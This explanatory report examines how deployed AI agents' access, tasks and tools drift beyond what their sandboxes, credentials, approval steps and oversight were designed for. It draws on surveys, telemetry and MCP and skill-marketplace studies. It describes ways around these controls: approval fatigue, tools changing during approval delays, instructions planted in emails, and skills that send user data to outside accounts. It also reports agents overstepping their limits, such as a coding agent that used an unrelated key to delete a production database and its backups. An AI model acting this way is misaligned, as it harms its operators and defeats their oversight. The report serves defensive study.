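# How deployed AI agents depart from the assumptions behind their controls

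## How controls on AI agents depend on predictions

An AI agent is a language model with tools, credentials and a goal, which chooses its own sequence of actions. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, compile reports and process paperwork. They also put controls on each agent: a sandbox that limits what it can reach, credentials that grant its permissions, steps that require a person's approval before an action goes ahead, and some form of human oversight. Designers settle most of this before the agent starts work, based on predictions about what the agent will do, which systems it will use and how often. After deployment, people connect new tools, give the agent more tasks and widen its access. A prediction that was sound at launch may be false six months later, even though the control based on it has not changed.

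Such a prediction is a design-time assumption. It can be about the agent (it will only read from this database), the systems around it (this address leads to our own server) or the people who work with it (a reviewer will have time to read the request).

### What an agent does

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, such as a database query, a web request or an email function. It produces a structured request to use one of them, the surrounding program carries out the request, and the model uses the result to decide on the next step. A run is one complete sequence of actions on a task. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent preparing a quarterly report. It may read customer records, query financial databases, fetch competitors' figures from the web, draw charts and email the result, and it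 may do the same job differently the next time. They have seen runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Programs called MCP servers provide these tools and data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories.

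The word "agent" also covers simpler systems. In a December 2024 engineering post, the AI developer Anthropic distinguished workflows, in which predefined code paths direct the model and its tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. Some of its customers called both "agents". A workflow is much easier to predict, so an operator whose "agent" follows a coded path faces milder forms of most of the difficulties described below.

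### The four controls

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and processes an agent can reach. The operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces the limit, so it does not depend on how the model behaves. A companion report on agents to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which can edit files only within the active workspace and has network access off by default. It also cites Anthropic's argument that file and network limits have to work together, because a compromised agent restricted in only one of these ways can escape through the other. A sandbox contains an agent's mistakes if everything that needs protection lies outside it and its openings lead only where its designers think they lead.

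An agent presents a credential, such as a key or an access token, to gain entry to another system. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes credentials from permissions and grants. A permission is one operation on one resource, such as writing to one code repository. A grant is the policy decision that confers permissions, and the credential is the means of exercising them. Authentication checks who is calling, and authorization determines whether the caller may do a particular thing. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a given request.

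A credential can fit an agent's work badly. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant with access to the code-hosting service GitHub. An older type of token with full repository scope lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of them with write access, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues of one repository, it needs two read-only tools. A narrower token would fit that task, but the user's next request is to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern a different repository.

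The usual standard for how much access a credential should grant is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined it as the rule that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. Another was to leave investigators fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up. Applying the rule requires knowing what the job is. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". A credential therefore limits the damage from an error if its permissions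 match the work the agent will do.

An approval step holds an agent's action until a person, or a substitute for one, allows it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends such steps for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any boundary the user has set, according to the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. An approval step protects us if reviewers have time to read each request, but there is some reason to doubt that they do read them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's own figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Those users could have been careful reviewers who saw mostly harmless requests, or tired ones who clicked through. Repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software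 practitioners make permission decisions.

Besides time to read, a reviewer needs consequential actions to trigger a request and the request to show what matters. The reviewer judges the action on the screen, but Kaptein and colleagues note that the steps leading up to it may already contain the violation. Some systems also store a decision and reuse it. Of the permission systems reviewed in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others adjust the agent's policy based on the user's past choices, with no way for the user to undo this, which treats one decision as valid in all future circumstances.

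Human oversight includes not only approval but also setting the agent's goal, watching its activity, stepping in during a run and examining the results afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that people in these roles have different information and workloads, so someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of its steps, and someone who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* adjusted how closely they watched according to the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time pressure they were under. Oversight therefore catches a problem if a person who would recognise it sees the relevant record while there is still time to act.

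| Control | Prediction | Result if the prediction is false |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Everything that needs protection lies outside the boundary, and each opening leads only to the expected destination | The boundary holds, but the agent can do harm inside it or through a permitted opening |
| Credential | The permissions match the agent's work | With too many, an error or a hostile instruction reaches further than anyone planned; with too few, work stops and someone widens the grant in a hurry |
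| Approval step | Reviewers have time to read each request, and the consequential actions trigger one | Reviewers approve without scrutiny, or a harmful action goes ahead with no request at all |
| Human oversight | Someone who would recognise a problem sees the record in time | People read the record after the damage, or never |

The controls themselves keep working in all of these cases. The sandbox still blocks what it blocked before, the token still works, and the approvals still have names beside them, so an inspector who checks only that each control is switched on will find nothing wrong. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the term "runtime assurance" for continued checking that an agent still behaves as it did when its operator validated it. One change can also undermine several controls together. If a team connects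 its agent to a new outside service, the sandbox gains an opening, the credential gains a permission, and reviewers start to receive an unfamiliar kind of request. Operators who layer their controls expect one layer to catch what another misses, but they get less protection than they expect when all the layers depend on the same forecast.

### Access drift, workflow expansion and new resource use

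Access drift is change over weeks or months in what an agent can or does reach, relative to what its operator approved. Workflow expansion is an agent taking on tasks, steps or hand-offs that nobody considered when designing its controls. New resource use is an agent's first use of a system, dataset, tool or destination outside the expected set. These changes often occur together. For example, a team may give an agent a new task that leads it to query a database for the first time, and if the queries continue, its access has drifted. The changes can also occur separately. An agent may acquire a permission and never use it, or take over a new type of case with the tools it already had.

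*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that moves from editing and testing to pushing its changes to a remote repository. The agent's model, surrounding software and list of capabilities stay the same, but its next action has larger consequences, and a person who authorised the editing and testing may not have thought about the push.

Authority has spread in this way in recorded incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy based on a corpus of incidents, classifies 44 of them as cases where permissions or decisions that users delegated for one purpose gradually extended into broader activities. In 16 of these cases, which involved less autonomous systems, the usual result was disclosure of material that the permission no longer covered or had never covered. In the other 28, the agent carried its access and authority into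 later activities beyond the original delegation. These incidents show that the pattern occurs, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it occurs among deployed agents in general.

A fall in the model's accuracy is a different problem from drift in the agent's access. An agent that goes from misreading one invoice in two hundred to misreading one in fifty does its job worse, but its access stays the same. Zhang and Zhang distinguish an agent's competence, meaning what it can infer or plan, from its authority, meaning the effects that the surrounding system will permit. An agent's access may drift even as it becomes more accurate, and people may give it more access because of its good record.

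In an injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, document or message, and the agent follows them as though its user had written them. Access drift can happen without an attacker, but it affects how much an attacker can gain, because injected instructions work with whatever permissions the agent has at the time.

Over-privilege means that an agent's permissions were too broad when they were first granted. A careful review at launch could find this, whereas drift begins after that review. Broad initial permissions do make later drift easier, because the agent can be put to new uses without anyone's consent. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "authorization drift" for a problem on a much shorter time scale, in which an agent exceeds its bounds within a single run with no attacker involved.

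### An invoice agent

Three sets of permissions make the comparison exact. The expected set, A, contains the permissions the designers foresaw. The granted set, G, contains those the agent holds, and the used set, U, contains those it used in a given period. This notation is specific to this report.

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The designers foresee it using four permissions: reading the invoice mailbox, reading purchase orders, entering a payment in the ledger, and sending messages to the accounts team. To save time, they assign the agent an existing accounts role, which adds six more, including permission to read supplier contracts, so G has 10 members at launch. In its first weeks the agent uses only the four foreseen permissions, so U equals A. It handles 40 cases a day. Six of them need approval because the sum is large or does not match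 the purchase order, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each.

Over the next six months, the staff give the agent two more permissions, to email suppliers and to update supplier records, so that it can chase missing details itself. G now contains 12 permissions. The agent uses 7 of them: the original 4, the 2 additions, and the permission to read contracts, which had come with the role. It handles 240 cases a day, of which 60 need approval.

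| | At launch | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions expected (A) | 4 | 4 |
| Permissions granted (G) | 10 | 12 |
| Permissions used (U) | 4 | 7 |
| Used but not expected | 0 | 3 |
| Granted but not used | 6 | 5 |
| Cases per day | 40 | 240 |
| Cases per day needing approval | 6 | 60 |
| Review time per day at 5 minutes each | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The permissions in U but not in A, written U \ A, measure the departure from the design, and their number rises from zero to three. An auditor who looked only for idle permissions would see an improvement over the same period, because the share of permissions the agent uses rose from 40% (4 of 10) at launch to 58% (7 of 12) now. A log of permission changes would show the two additions but not that the agent had started reading the contracts, which it had permission to do from the first day.

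Requests for approval have grown tenfold while cases have grown sixfold, because the share of cases that need approval has risen from 15% to 25%. If the reviewer still has only half an hour a day to review them, that leaves 30 seconds per request.

One limit of counting permissions is that the result depends on how finely one divides them. If the company adds a subsidiary's accounts to the same ledger, "entering a payment in the ledger" may still count as one permission, although it now gives the agent access to more money. Sets of permissions also leave out the order in which the agent uses them. Kaptein and colleagues observe that a database read is harmless on its own but may be a leak when an external email follows it. After six months, the invoice agent can both read contracts and email suppliers. There was a sensible reason for each permission, but nobody has assessed the two together.

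### Ordinary software and human staff

Designers of ordinary software also grant it more permissions than they expect it to use, often far more. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub were over-privileged. In a conventional program, most of the extra permissions go unused because the code never calls on them. A conventional invoice program, for example, calls the functions its programmers wrote into it. The set of possible calls changes when someone releases a new version, which is also a natural time for a review.

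An agent's model chooses at run time which tools to call, in what order and with what arguments, and it may choose differently the next time it does the same task. Kaptein and colleagues add that the number of steps varies, that agents delegate to other agents, and that an agent able to run code can write itself new tools, although they think most agents now in companies cannot do this freely. Their paper is conceptual, without experiments, and two of its three authors work at a vendor, Kyvvu. But the main point needs little evidence beyond the definition of an agent. An operator can read a program's code to learn which permissions it might use next month, but an agent has no equivalent text to read, so the only firm limit on U is G.

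This problem is an old one for people, who also choose their own steps. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated permissions with an airline, where a reservation agent might be allowed to make and cancel bookings, and a boarding agent might also be allowed to print the passenger lists for his flights. If a boarding agent moves to reservations and can still print the lists, his access has drifted. Saltzer and Schroeder held that provisions for changing permissions are "at least as important as those for static specification of protection intent".

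Professional responsibility, an organisation's norms and career incentives also restrain human staff. Agents do not inherently have these restraints, which is why *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats controls designed around human staff as not directly transferable to agents. A clerk who finds that she can change a supplier's bank details may well ask whether that is her job. Developers can build an agent to stop and ask too, but someone has to predict when it should.

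Growth in volume is also more noticeable when people do the work. An accounts department would probably have to hire to go from 40 invoices a day to 240, and a manager would have to decide what the new staff may open. The agent can handle the extra invoices without anyone making that decision.

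## Why an agent's access grows beyond what was approved

The invoice agent got most of its unexpected permissions from an existing accounts role, and nobody chose them individually. An agent can gain a lot of access this way, through an account, key or sign-in that already existed. Permissions also tend to outlast the work that justified them.

### Borrowed accounts and OAuth grants

An agent needs credentials for every system it uses, and the quickest solution is often to lend it an existing account. The most direct evidence of this comes from telemetry, the records that a vendor's software collects automatically from its customers' systems. Nudge Security sells software that finds the online services and AI tools a company's employees use. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it*, which covers Nudge's November 2026 results, reports that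 some platforms give an agent its own account, but that agents often run on the credentials of the employee who built them or on a connection that a team shares. The article gives no figure for how often this happens. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven agents, and about 44% had more than ten. More than half had agents on two or more platforms, so their security staff had more than one set of permission settings to check.

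An agent that a sales manager builds in the customer database can reach everything she can, including records she needed for an earlier job and has forgotten about. If the agent acts with her current rights, it gains a permission whenever she does, and nobody reviews the agent when she joins a new project. If it uses a key she created earlier, it may keep its old access after she changes roles, a risk Nudge also warns about. In both cases the logs show the manager's name, so an investigator will struggle to tell her actions from the agent's.

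An agent can also gain access through a shared service account, which is an account that several programs use and that belongs to no one person. If the finance team's reporting program needs the payroll tables, an administrator adds that permission to the account, and an agent on the same account can then read payroll too. Removing permissions later is harder than adding them, because the reporting program may need a permission that the agent doesn't.

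Many of the connections that Nudge observed use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application access to their account in another without handing over a password. Suppose an employee wants an AI tool to summarise her email. The tool sends her to the email provider's sign-in page, which lists the permissions the tool is requesting. She clicks "allow", and the provider issues the tool a token to include with later requests. The token may expire within an hour, but the provider often issues a second one that the tool can exchange for new tokens, so the tool keeps its access without her having to approve it again.

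Help Net Security reports that such a grant stays in place until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. Nudge found at least one integration with Anthropic in 74% of organisations and one with OpenAI in 67%, and most of these were OAuth grants. The data travels directly between cloud services, so monitoring tools on the company's own network miss it. An attack in 2025 showed the danger of old grants. Attackers stole tokens that customers had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool from Salesloft, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' accounts with Salesforce, a provider of customer databases.

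### Permissions that outlive the work

Approval steps can also leave lasting permissions behind. When a coding agent asks to run a command, the user can often choose between allowing it once and always allowing commands of that kind. A developer who is tired of prompts might always allow the package installer because the agent wants one well-known library. Three months later, the same rule still lets the agent install any package without asking, even though the developer considered only that one library. The rule may be difficult to undo, because few of the permission systems reviewed in *How Agents Ask for Permission* clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

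People also leave whole agents switched on after they stop using them. Arrakis Security, another vendor, examined thousands of agents in customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. The 76% probably overstates how many agents the companies had abandoned, because some agents run only once a quarter and would count as dormant for about a month before each run. The 44% is a better estimate, because a quarterly agent would not reach 180 days unless it missed a run. That figure could still include agents that run once a year, such as one that prepares the annual accounts.

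A dormant agent's used set U is empty, but its granted set G has not shrunk. The agent does no harm while idle, but someone else may be able to start it. A webhook is a web address that starts an agent when it receives a message. In the Arrakis data, about a quarter of the dormant agents had a webhook that accepted unsigned messages from outside the organisation. Of all the agents examined, 19% had keys or tokens in their configurations that never expired. Arrakis's chief executive said that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it".

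His explanation is plausible, and other vendors have found related problems. Delinea (2026), which sells software for controlling access, surveyed 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders in the US and UK and found agents that had kept operating after the person who deployed them left the organisation, though its press release gives the proportion only as "a sizable share". Its earlier survey of over 2,000 IT decision-makers, published in March, found that 59% of organisations lacked a workable alternative to standing privileged access for agents and other machine accounts (Delinea, 2026). One alternative is to issue a credential for a single task and let it expire, but many companies seem to lack the means to do so.

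### Permissions that combine across agents

Several agents together can do something that none of them could do alone. Suppose the company with the invoice agent adds a second agent, which reads the supplier records and pays approved invoices on their due dates. Of the two, only the invoice agent can change a supplier's bank details, and only the payment agent can send money. If the invoice agent changes the details by mistake, or because of an instruction planted in an email, the payment agent may send money to the wrong account, even though neither agent has gained a permission since it was approved.

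Accountants guard against this with segregation of duties, the rule that one person should not both set up a payee and pay it. Two agents with separate accounts technically satisfy that rule even if one acts on whatever the other writes. The conflict is hard to notice when the two permissions are in different applications. Only 46% of the finance leaders in the Delinea survey said they continuously monitored and managed cumulative access across applications.

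Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before deployment. Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can send each other messages. The next step is to measure how widely the pair's permissions spread across the organisation. Parisel treats the company as a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, divisions at depth 1, teams at depth 2 and individual resources below them. If D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains two different resources, the distance between them is

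distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Ignoring F, two resources in different divisions are 1/2 apart, two in the same division but different teams are 1/8 apart, and two in the same team are 1/32 apart. Each level changes the distance by a factor of four, so the sensitivity multiplier can adjust the result within a level but never reverse the order of the levels.

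When two agents share a resource, the first agent's potential influence on the second is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. If this reaches a threshold the company has chosen, Parisel draws an arrow from the first agent to the second. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes its own actions and those of every agent reachable by following the arrows. An arrow means only that the first agent could influence the second, and data may not have passed between them.

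This method can miss dangerous combinations within a single division, as the payment example shows. If both agents have permissions only within the finance division, the distance between their resources is at most 2 × 1/8, or 0.25. A company that set its threshold at 0.5, to catch influence between divisions, would draw no arrow between the agents, although together they can misdirect a payment. Parisel says that the distance measures organisational spread, not the severity of an operation, and leaves such local interactions to ordinary access controls. The paper is a theory with an illustrative example, so it does not show how common dangerous combinations are.

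Help Net Security reports that some of the agents Arrakis examined could pass a task to another agent running under separate credentials. The first agent receives the output without receiving the permissions used to produce it, so an auditor who lists only the first agent's permissions will miss part of what it can obtain.

### What companies report

Surveys cover more companies than the telemetry does, but they record what people believe about their agents. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff, conducted between 26 May and 3 June 2026. Half of the respondents worked in IT or security and half in development or engineering. The sponsor, 1Password, sells tools for managing passwords and other credentials.

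In September, Delinea (2026) published two surveys covering 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees. All worked in organisations that use AI and have at least 500 employees, across eight countries. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, has the smallest sample, with 228 responses from IT and security professionals collected online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

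| Subject of the question | Result | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Whether agents access data the company has not approved | 41% say they do | Atwell |
| Whether developers give agents access that continues after a task | 40% of developers do | Atwell |
| Whether, over the previous 12 months, any AI tool or agent reached sensitive data that it was not meant to | 87% of IT leaders say one did | Delinea |
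| Which identity an agent uses (more than one answer possible) | 52% an application's identity, 43% a shared account, 36% the agent's own, 31% a person's | Baron |
| How often agents inherit access meant for a person or another system | 52% sometimes or often, 29% rarely or never, 19% unsure | Baron |
| Whether agents often receive more access than their tasks need | 74% agree (53% somewhat, 21% strongly) | Baron |

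In the Delinea survey, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* reports from the same survey that in half of cases the company let the agent act with the rights of whoever launched it. Some IT leaders described this as a way to limit the agent, and it does keep the agent within its user's permissions, but those may include privileges the user has accumulated over years. In addition, 34% of the IT respondents said the most recent grant of access to an AI tool had come from a business team without oversight or an employee without formal approval.

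### How far to trust these figures

The respondents may not have been able to know the answers. Atwell concedes that nobody can offer "more than a best guess" about which systems agents are accessing, and a third of the IT and security staff in that survey did not know how many agents or other machine accounts their company used. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% could not very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, and a third were unsure how often their company replaced agents' credentials. Another survey from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), commissioned by the agent-security vendor Token Security, found that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about. The security company Rubrik surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and 23% claimed full visibility of their agents. Rubrik's researchers thought that figure was probably too high, according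 to IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen*. Poor visibility could make the reported rates of violations too low or too high, since people may miss real violations or assume violations that did not happen.

Several of the questions are also imprecise. The 87% in the Delinea survey includes suspected cases as well as reported ones, and covers AI tools in general, not only agents. According to Clubic, about three-quarters of those cases were confirmed, which would lower the figure to roughly 65% of the IT leaders. The 41% in the 1Password survey is presented as a share of organisations, although the respondents were individual employees.

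Atwell also writes that agents are accessing roughly twice as much data as they are approved to access, which would concern the used set U. In the description of the accompanying chart, they *can* access twice as much, which would concern the granted set G. An operator would respond differently to each. Either way, the comparison covers categories of data, such as personnel records or internal systems, so it does not mean that agents read twice the volume.

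All of these sponsors sell something that would reduce the problem they describe. The answers may still be accurate, but the sponsors' interest affects which questions they ask and which results they put in the headline. It is easy to agree "somewhat" that agents often get more access than they need. Yet 57% of the same respondents were moderately or very confident that their agents had clear identities and suitably limited access. The telemetry doesn't rely on people's guesses, but it comes from companies that had already bought, or were trying, a product for finding this kind of exposure. They may have worse problems than other companies, or they may be more careful.

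The largest gap is that none of this work follows the same agents over time. A single survey can only show how much access agents have on one date. An agent with too many permissions in September may have gained them gradually, which would be drift, or held them since launch, which would not.

Comparing successive editions does not solve this. In an earlier set of telemetry that Nudge Security (2026) published in February, Anthropic's products were present in 77.8% of organisations, according to a summary in NHI Mgmt Group's *AI adoption and governance*. The November figure was 94.5%. Some of that rise may come from a change in Nudge's customer base, and the presence of a supplier's product is weak evidence of any agent's permissions. Delinea's two general surveys are also hard to compare, because their questions and samples were different. In March, fewer than one in three organisations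 validated the activity of agents and machine accounts in real time, and in September about half checked AI access against policy in real time. The higher September figure is therefore not evidence of progress.

Arrakis comes closest to a measurement over time, because each agent's last run shows how long its access has gone unused, but it doesn't show whether the access grew. To measure that, researchers would need to compare each agent's permissions at approval with its permissions some months later, ideally at companies that weren't drawn from a vendor's customers. No independent or academic study seems to have done this. I think the current evidence shows that each route exists and that many companies recognise it, but not how fast a typical agent's access grows.

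### Excess permissions before agents

The two figures in the previous section suggest that companies were careless with permissions long before they had agents. Parkinson and colleagues trace the 1% figure for cloud permissions to a March 2023 Microsoft blog post announcing new features for the company's own identity product. The 99.8% figure for GitHub workflows comes from a paper by Koishybayev and colleagues at the 2022 USENIX Security Symposium. Microsoft's figure is the share of permissions in use, or U as a fraction of G. The GitHub figure is the share of workflows with at least one unnecessary permission, so a workflow with one counts the same as a workflow with fifty.

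Parkinson and colleagues point out that excess authority persists because its holders never use most of it. An unused permission causes no errors or complaints, while removing it might break something. A manager could go ten years with permission to delete a database and never think of doing so. The permission would matter only if an attacker took over her account or she made an unusual mistake.

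An agent that inherits a person's account may use permissions that the person never used. It searches the available tools for a way to finish the task, and it has no habits or job description to steer it away from the ones the person ignored. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. Those scenarios were prepared for the test. Nobody appears to have measured what share of their permissions deployed agents use, which would be the proper comparison with Microsoft's 1%.

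Even a small increase could matter, though. If an account has 1,000 permissions and its owner uses 10, an agent on the same account that uses just 1% of the other 990 roughly doubles the number in use, and nobody has had reason to think about the new ones.

In April 2026, a coding agent working in a test environment at PocketOS used a key unrelated to its task and deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds, Clubic reports. The key would have allowed the same access if the agent had never used it, and a permissions audit might have listed it as one more unused credential.

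## How tools change after an agent is allowed to use them

An agent can also reach something new without any change to its permissions. Other people write and run most of its tools. They release new versions and move the tools to other machines, and the outside services the tools rely on change too. Suppose the tool that updates supplier records in the invoice example starts sending a copy of each record to an outside address. The agent's granted set G still has 12 members, because permission to use that tool counts as one member regardless of what the tool does.

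### How an agent finds and calls a tool

An agent that uses MCP runs inside a host, such as a coding program or a chat application, which connects to one or more MCP servers. The host requests a list of tools from each server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts and the values they can take. The host passes these to the model and forwards the model's tool calls to the server, which runs its own code.

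Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that an ordinary request contains only the tool's name and the arguments. It does not identify the code that will run, so the model cannot check that the description it read belongs to that code. An administrator may switch the server to a different release after the model reads the description but before the code runs, and this is more likely if the request waits an hour for approval.

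The official Model Context Protocol (2024) specification states that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. It also advises servers that support change notices to send one when their list of tools changes. The notice does not identify what changed, so the host has to fetch the new list and compare it with the old one.

### What an approval attaches to

Few hosts seem to compare a tool with the version the user approved. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, surveyed eight MCP products to see what happens when an approved tool starts to accept more kinds of input. They ran four of the products, read the source code of a fifth and relied on documentation for the other three. The code editor VS Code and the coding agent Claude Code match approvals to the tool's name, so an old approval covers the new version. One developer toolkit could flag changed tools, but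 only if the developer turned that feature on. A security scanner compared descriptions and gave no warning when only the arguments changed. None of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine asked for a new approval, and they could not determine what the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, do.

A tool's name can stay the same while its arguments change. Ameur and colleagues give the example of Desktop Commander, a server with a tool that runs commands on the user's computer. In release 0.1.34, the tool accepted a command and a time limit. In 0.1.35, it also accepted a choice of shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old request still worked, so a developer would call the update compatible, but a company that had written its rules about permitted commands for one shell could no longer rely on them. In other updates, a Firecrawl tool gained an argument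 for a web address to notify, and a GitLab tool gained one for the target project.

A tool's code can also change while its description and arguments stay the same, so an operator who compares definitions will not see the change. Kim and Kang tested two releases of DBHub, a database server, with identical tool definitions. The older release altered a database that was meant to be read-only, and the newer one refused the same request in all five runs.

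Changing a tool's default can reverse the effect of a request. GitHub's MCP server has a tool that creates a code repository. If the request doesn't specify whether the repository should be private, version 1.4 makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public. If an administrator returns to version 1.3 while a request is waiting, a repository approved as private can be created as public. Kim and Kang reproduced this with recorders in place of the real service. In one test, four copies of the server sat behind a single network address. An update replaced them with the older release without changing the address, and every waiting request became a request for a public repository. Kim and Kang also ran a commercial model in a real host with an invented tool whose default changed during the approval delay, and all 12 delayed requests had the new effect.

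A version number identifies a tool more precisely than a name or an address does, but it covers only the server's own code. That code usually depends on libraries and online services that have their own versions.

### How often tools change

Four studies published in 2026 measure different aspects of these changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a census of the public MCP registry, where developers list their servers. In August 2026, the registry held 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had more than one published version. Kraishan compared each version with the next and found changes to the description, software packages or network addresses in 51.1% of these servers. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same.

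Most of the silent changes were to descriptions, and Kraishan counts any edit to a description, even a typo fix. Counting only servers that published again also raises both percentages. The servers that changed make up about 21% of the whole registry.

More seriously, 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with several versions, moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most were "surely routine migrations", but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and MCP has no way to notify the client that its data now goes to another machine.

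The registry holds no tool definitions, so Kraishan could not see whether the tools changed. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) has the same limitation. It draws on 120 observations of the registry over 89 days, from April to July 2026, covering 19,099 servers. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed, but only 3.3% had a change to their description, which is at most 100 characters long. About three-quarters of servers' entries never changed, while the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes. Because the same few servers change repeatedly, an operator who extrapolated from the typical daily rate of 1.5% would expect 36% of entries to change in a month, about three times the actual share.

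New servers change the most. In a group that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. Kraishan similarly found that half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published. An operator who waits a couple of months before approving a new server may avoid much of this change, at least in the registry entry.

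For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers and compared the tools in each server's earliest version with those in its latest. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%. Some of the modified tools probably had only their descriptions reworded, since this was one of the most common changes. The servers' histories differed in length, so the 54.6% cannot be converted into a monthly rate.

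Liu and colleagues tested remote servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. When a tool stops working, someone may rush to connect a replacement and review it less than the original. Agents also did worse on a set of altered servers, where task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model wrote the alterations because many real old versions no longer ran.

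Only one of the four studies tested what live tools returned over time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, chose 59 read-only tools on 16 public servers and recorded their answers to a set of requests. They sent each request three times at the start to measure the normal variation in the answers, then repeated the whole set eleven times over 77 days. They kept every server at its original version number, but the answers from seven tools still changed by more than their normal variation.

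Three of the seven tools reported the weather, so their answers were supposed to change. Another three changed after the researchers reinstalled the tools' servers at the same version numbers. The installer had apparently fetched a different version of a shared library, which worded its error messages differently. The seventh tool recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. Its answers moved steadily away from the recorded ones and reached the maximum on the study's scale of difference by day 55, while two other tools on the same server did not change. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the documentation service behind the tool but could not identify the cause.

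None of these seven changes gave an agent more access, and Chen and colleagues found no sign of malice in any of them. But the changes show that a tool's behaviour can change even when its version number is fixed. The true number of changes may have been higher, because 18 of the 59 tools returned only errors, which would hide any change in their normal answers.

### Installable skills

Users can also extend an agent by installing skills. A skill is a package containing a short summary of its purpose, plain-language instructions and, often, scripts. The agent reads the summaries to choose a skill that suits the request, then loads its instructions and runs any scripts. Installing a skill may add no permission to G, but it can lead the agent to use permissions it had not used before.

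*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a skill that records a user's periods of concentrated work. If the user asks for a chart of the last seven days, the agent needs to read the local records and draw the chart. The skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the computer and its command history.

Wu and colleagues collected 68,312 usable skills from public marketplaces to measure how common this is. They mapped the actions in each skill's instructions and scripts, then used a language model to pick out suspicious actions and write user requests that would trigger them. For each suspicious action, they ran the skill in an isolated environment with and without it. An action counted as over-privileged if the request did not authorise it or if the agent could complete the task without it. They found at least one over-privileged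 action in 6,590 skills (9.6%).

A language model also judged the results, but people reviewed a sample of 300 positive cases and, after weighting, agreed with 94%. The figure is a reasonable estimate of how many skills can exceed a request. It does not measure how often they do so in ordinary use, because a skill counted if it exceeded a single generated request. The study also measured the skills at only one point in time, so they may have had the excess privileges from the start. Of the 6,590 skills, 5,541 had an over-privileged action in their written instructions and 1,498 had one in their code, with some overlap, so a reviewer who checked only the code would miss most of these skills.

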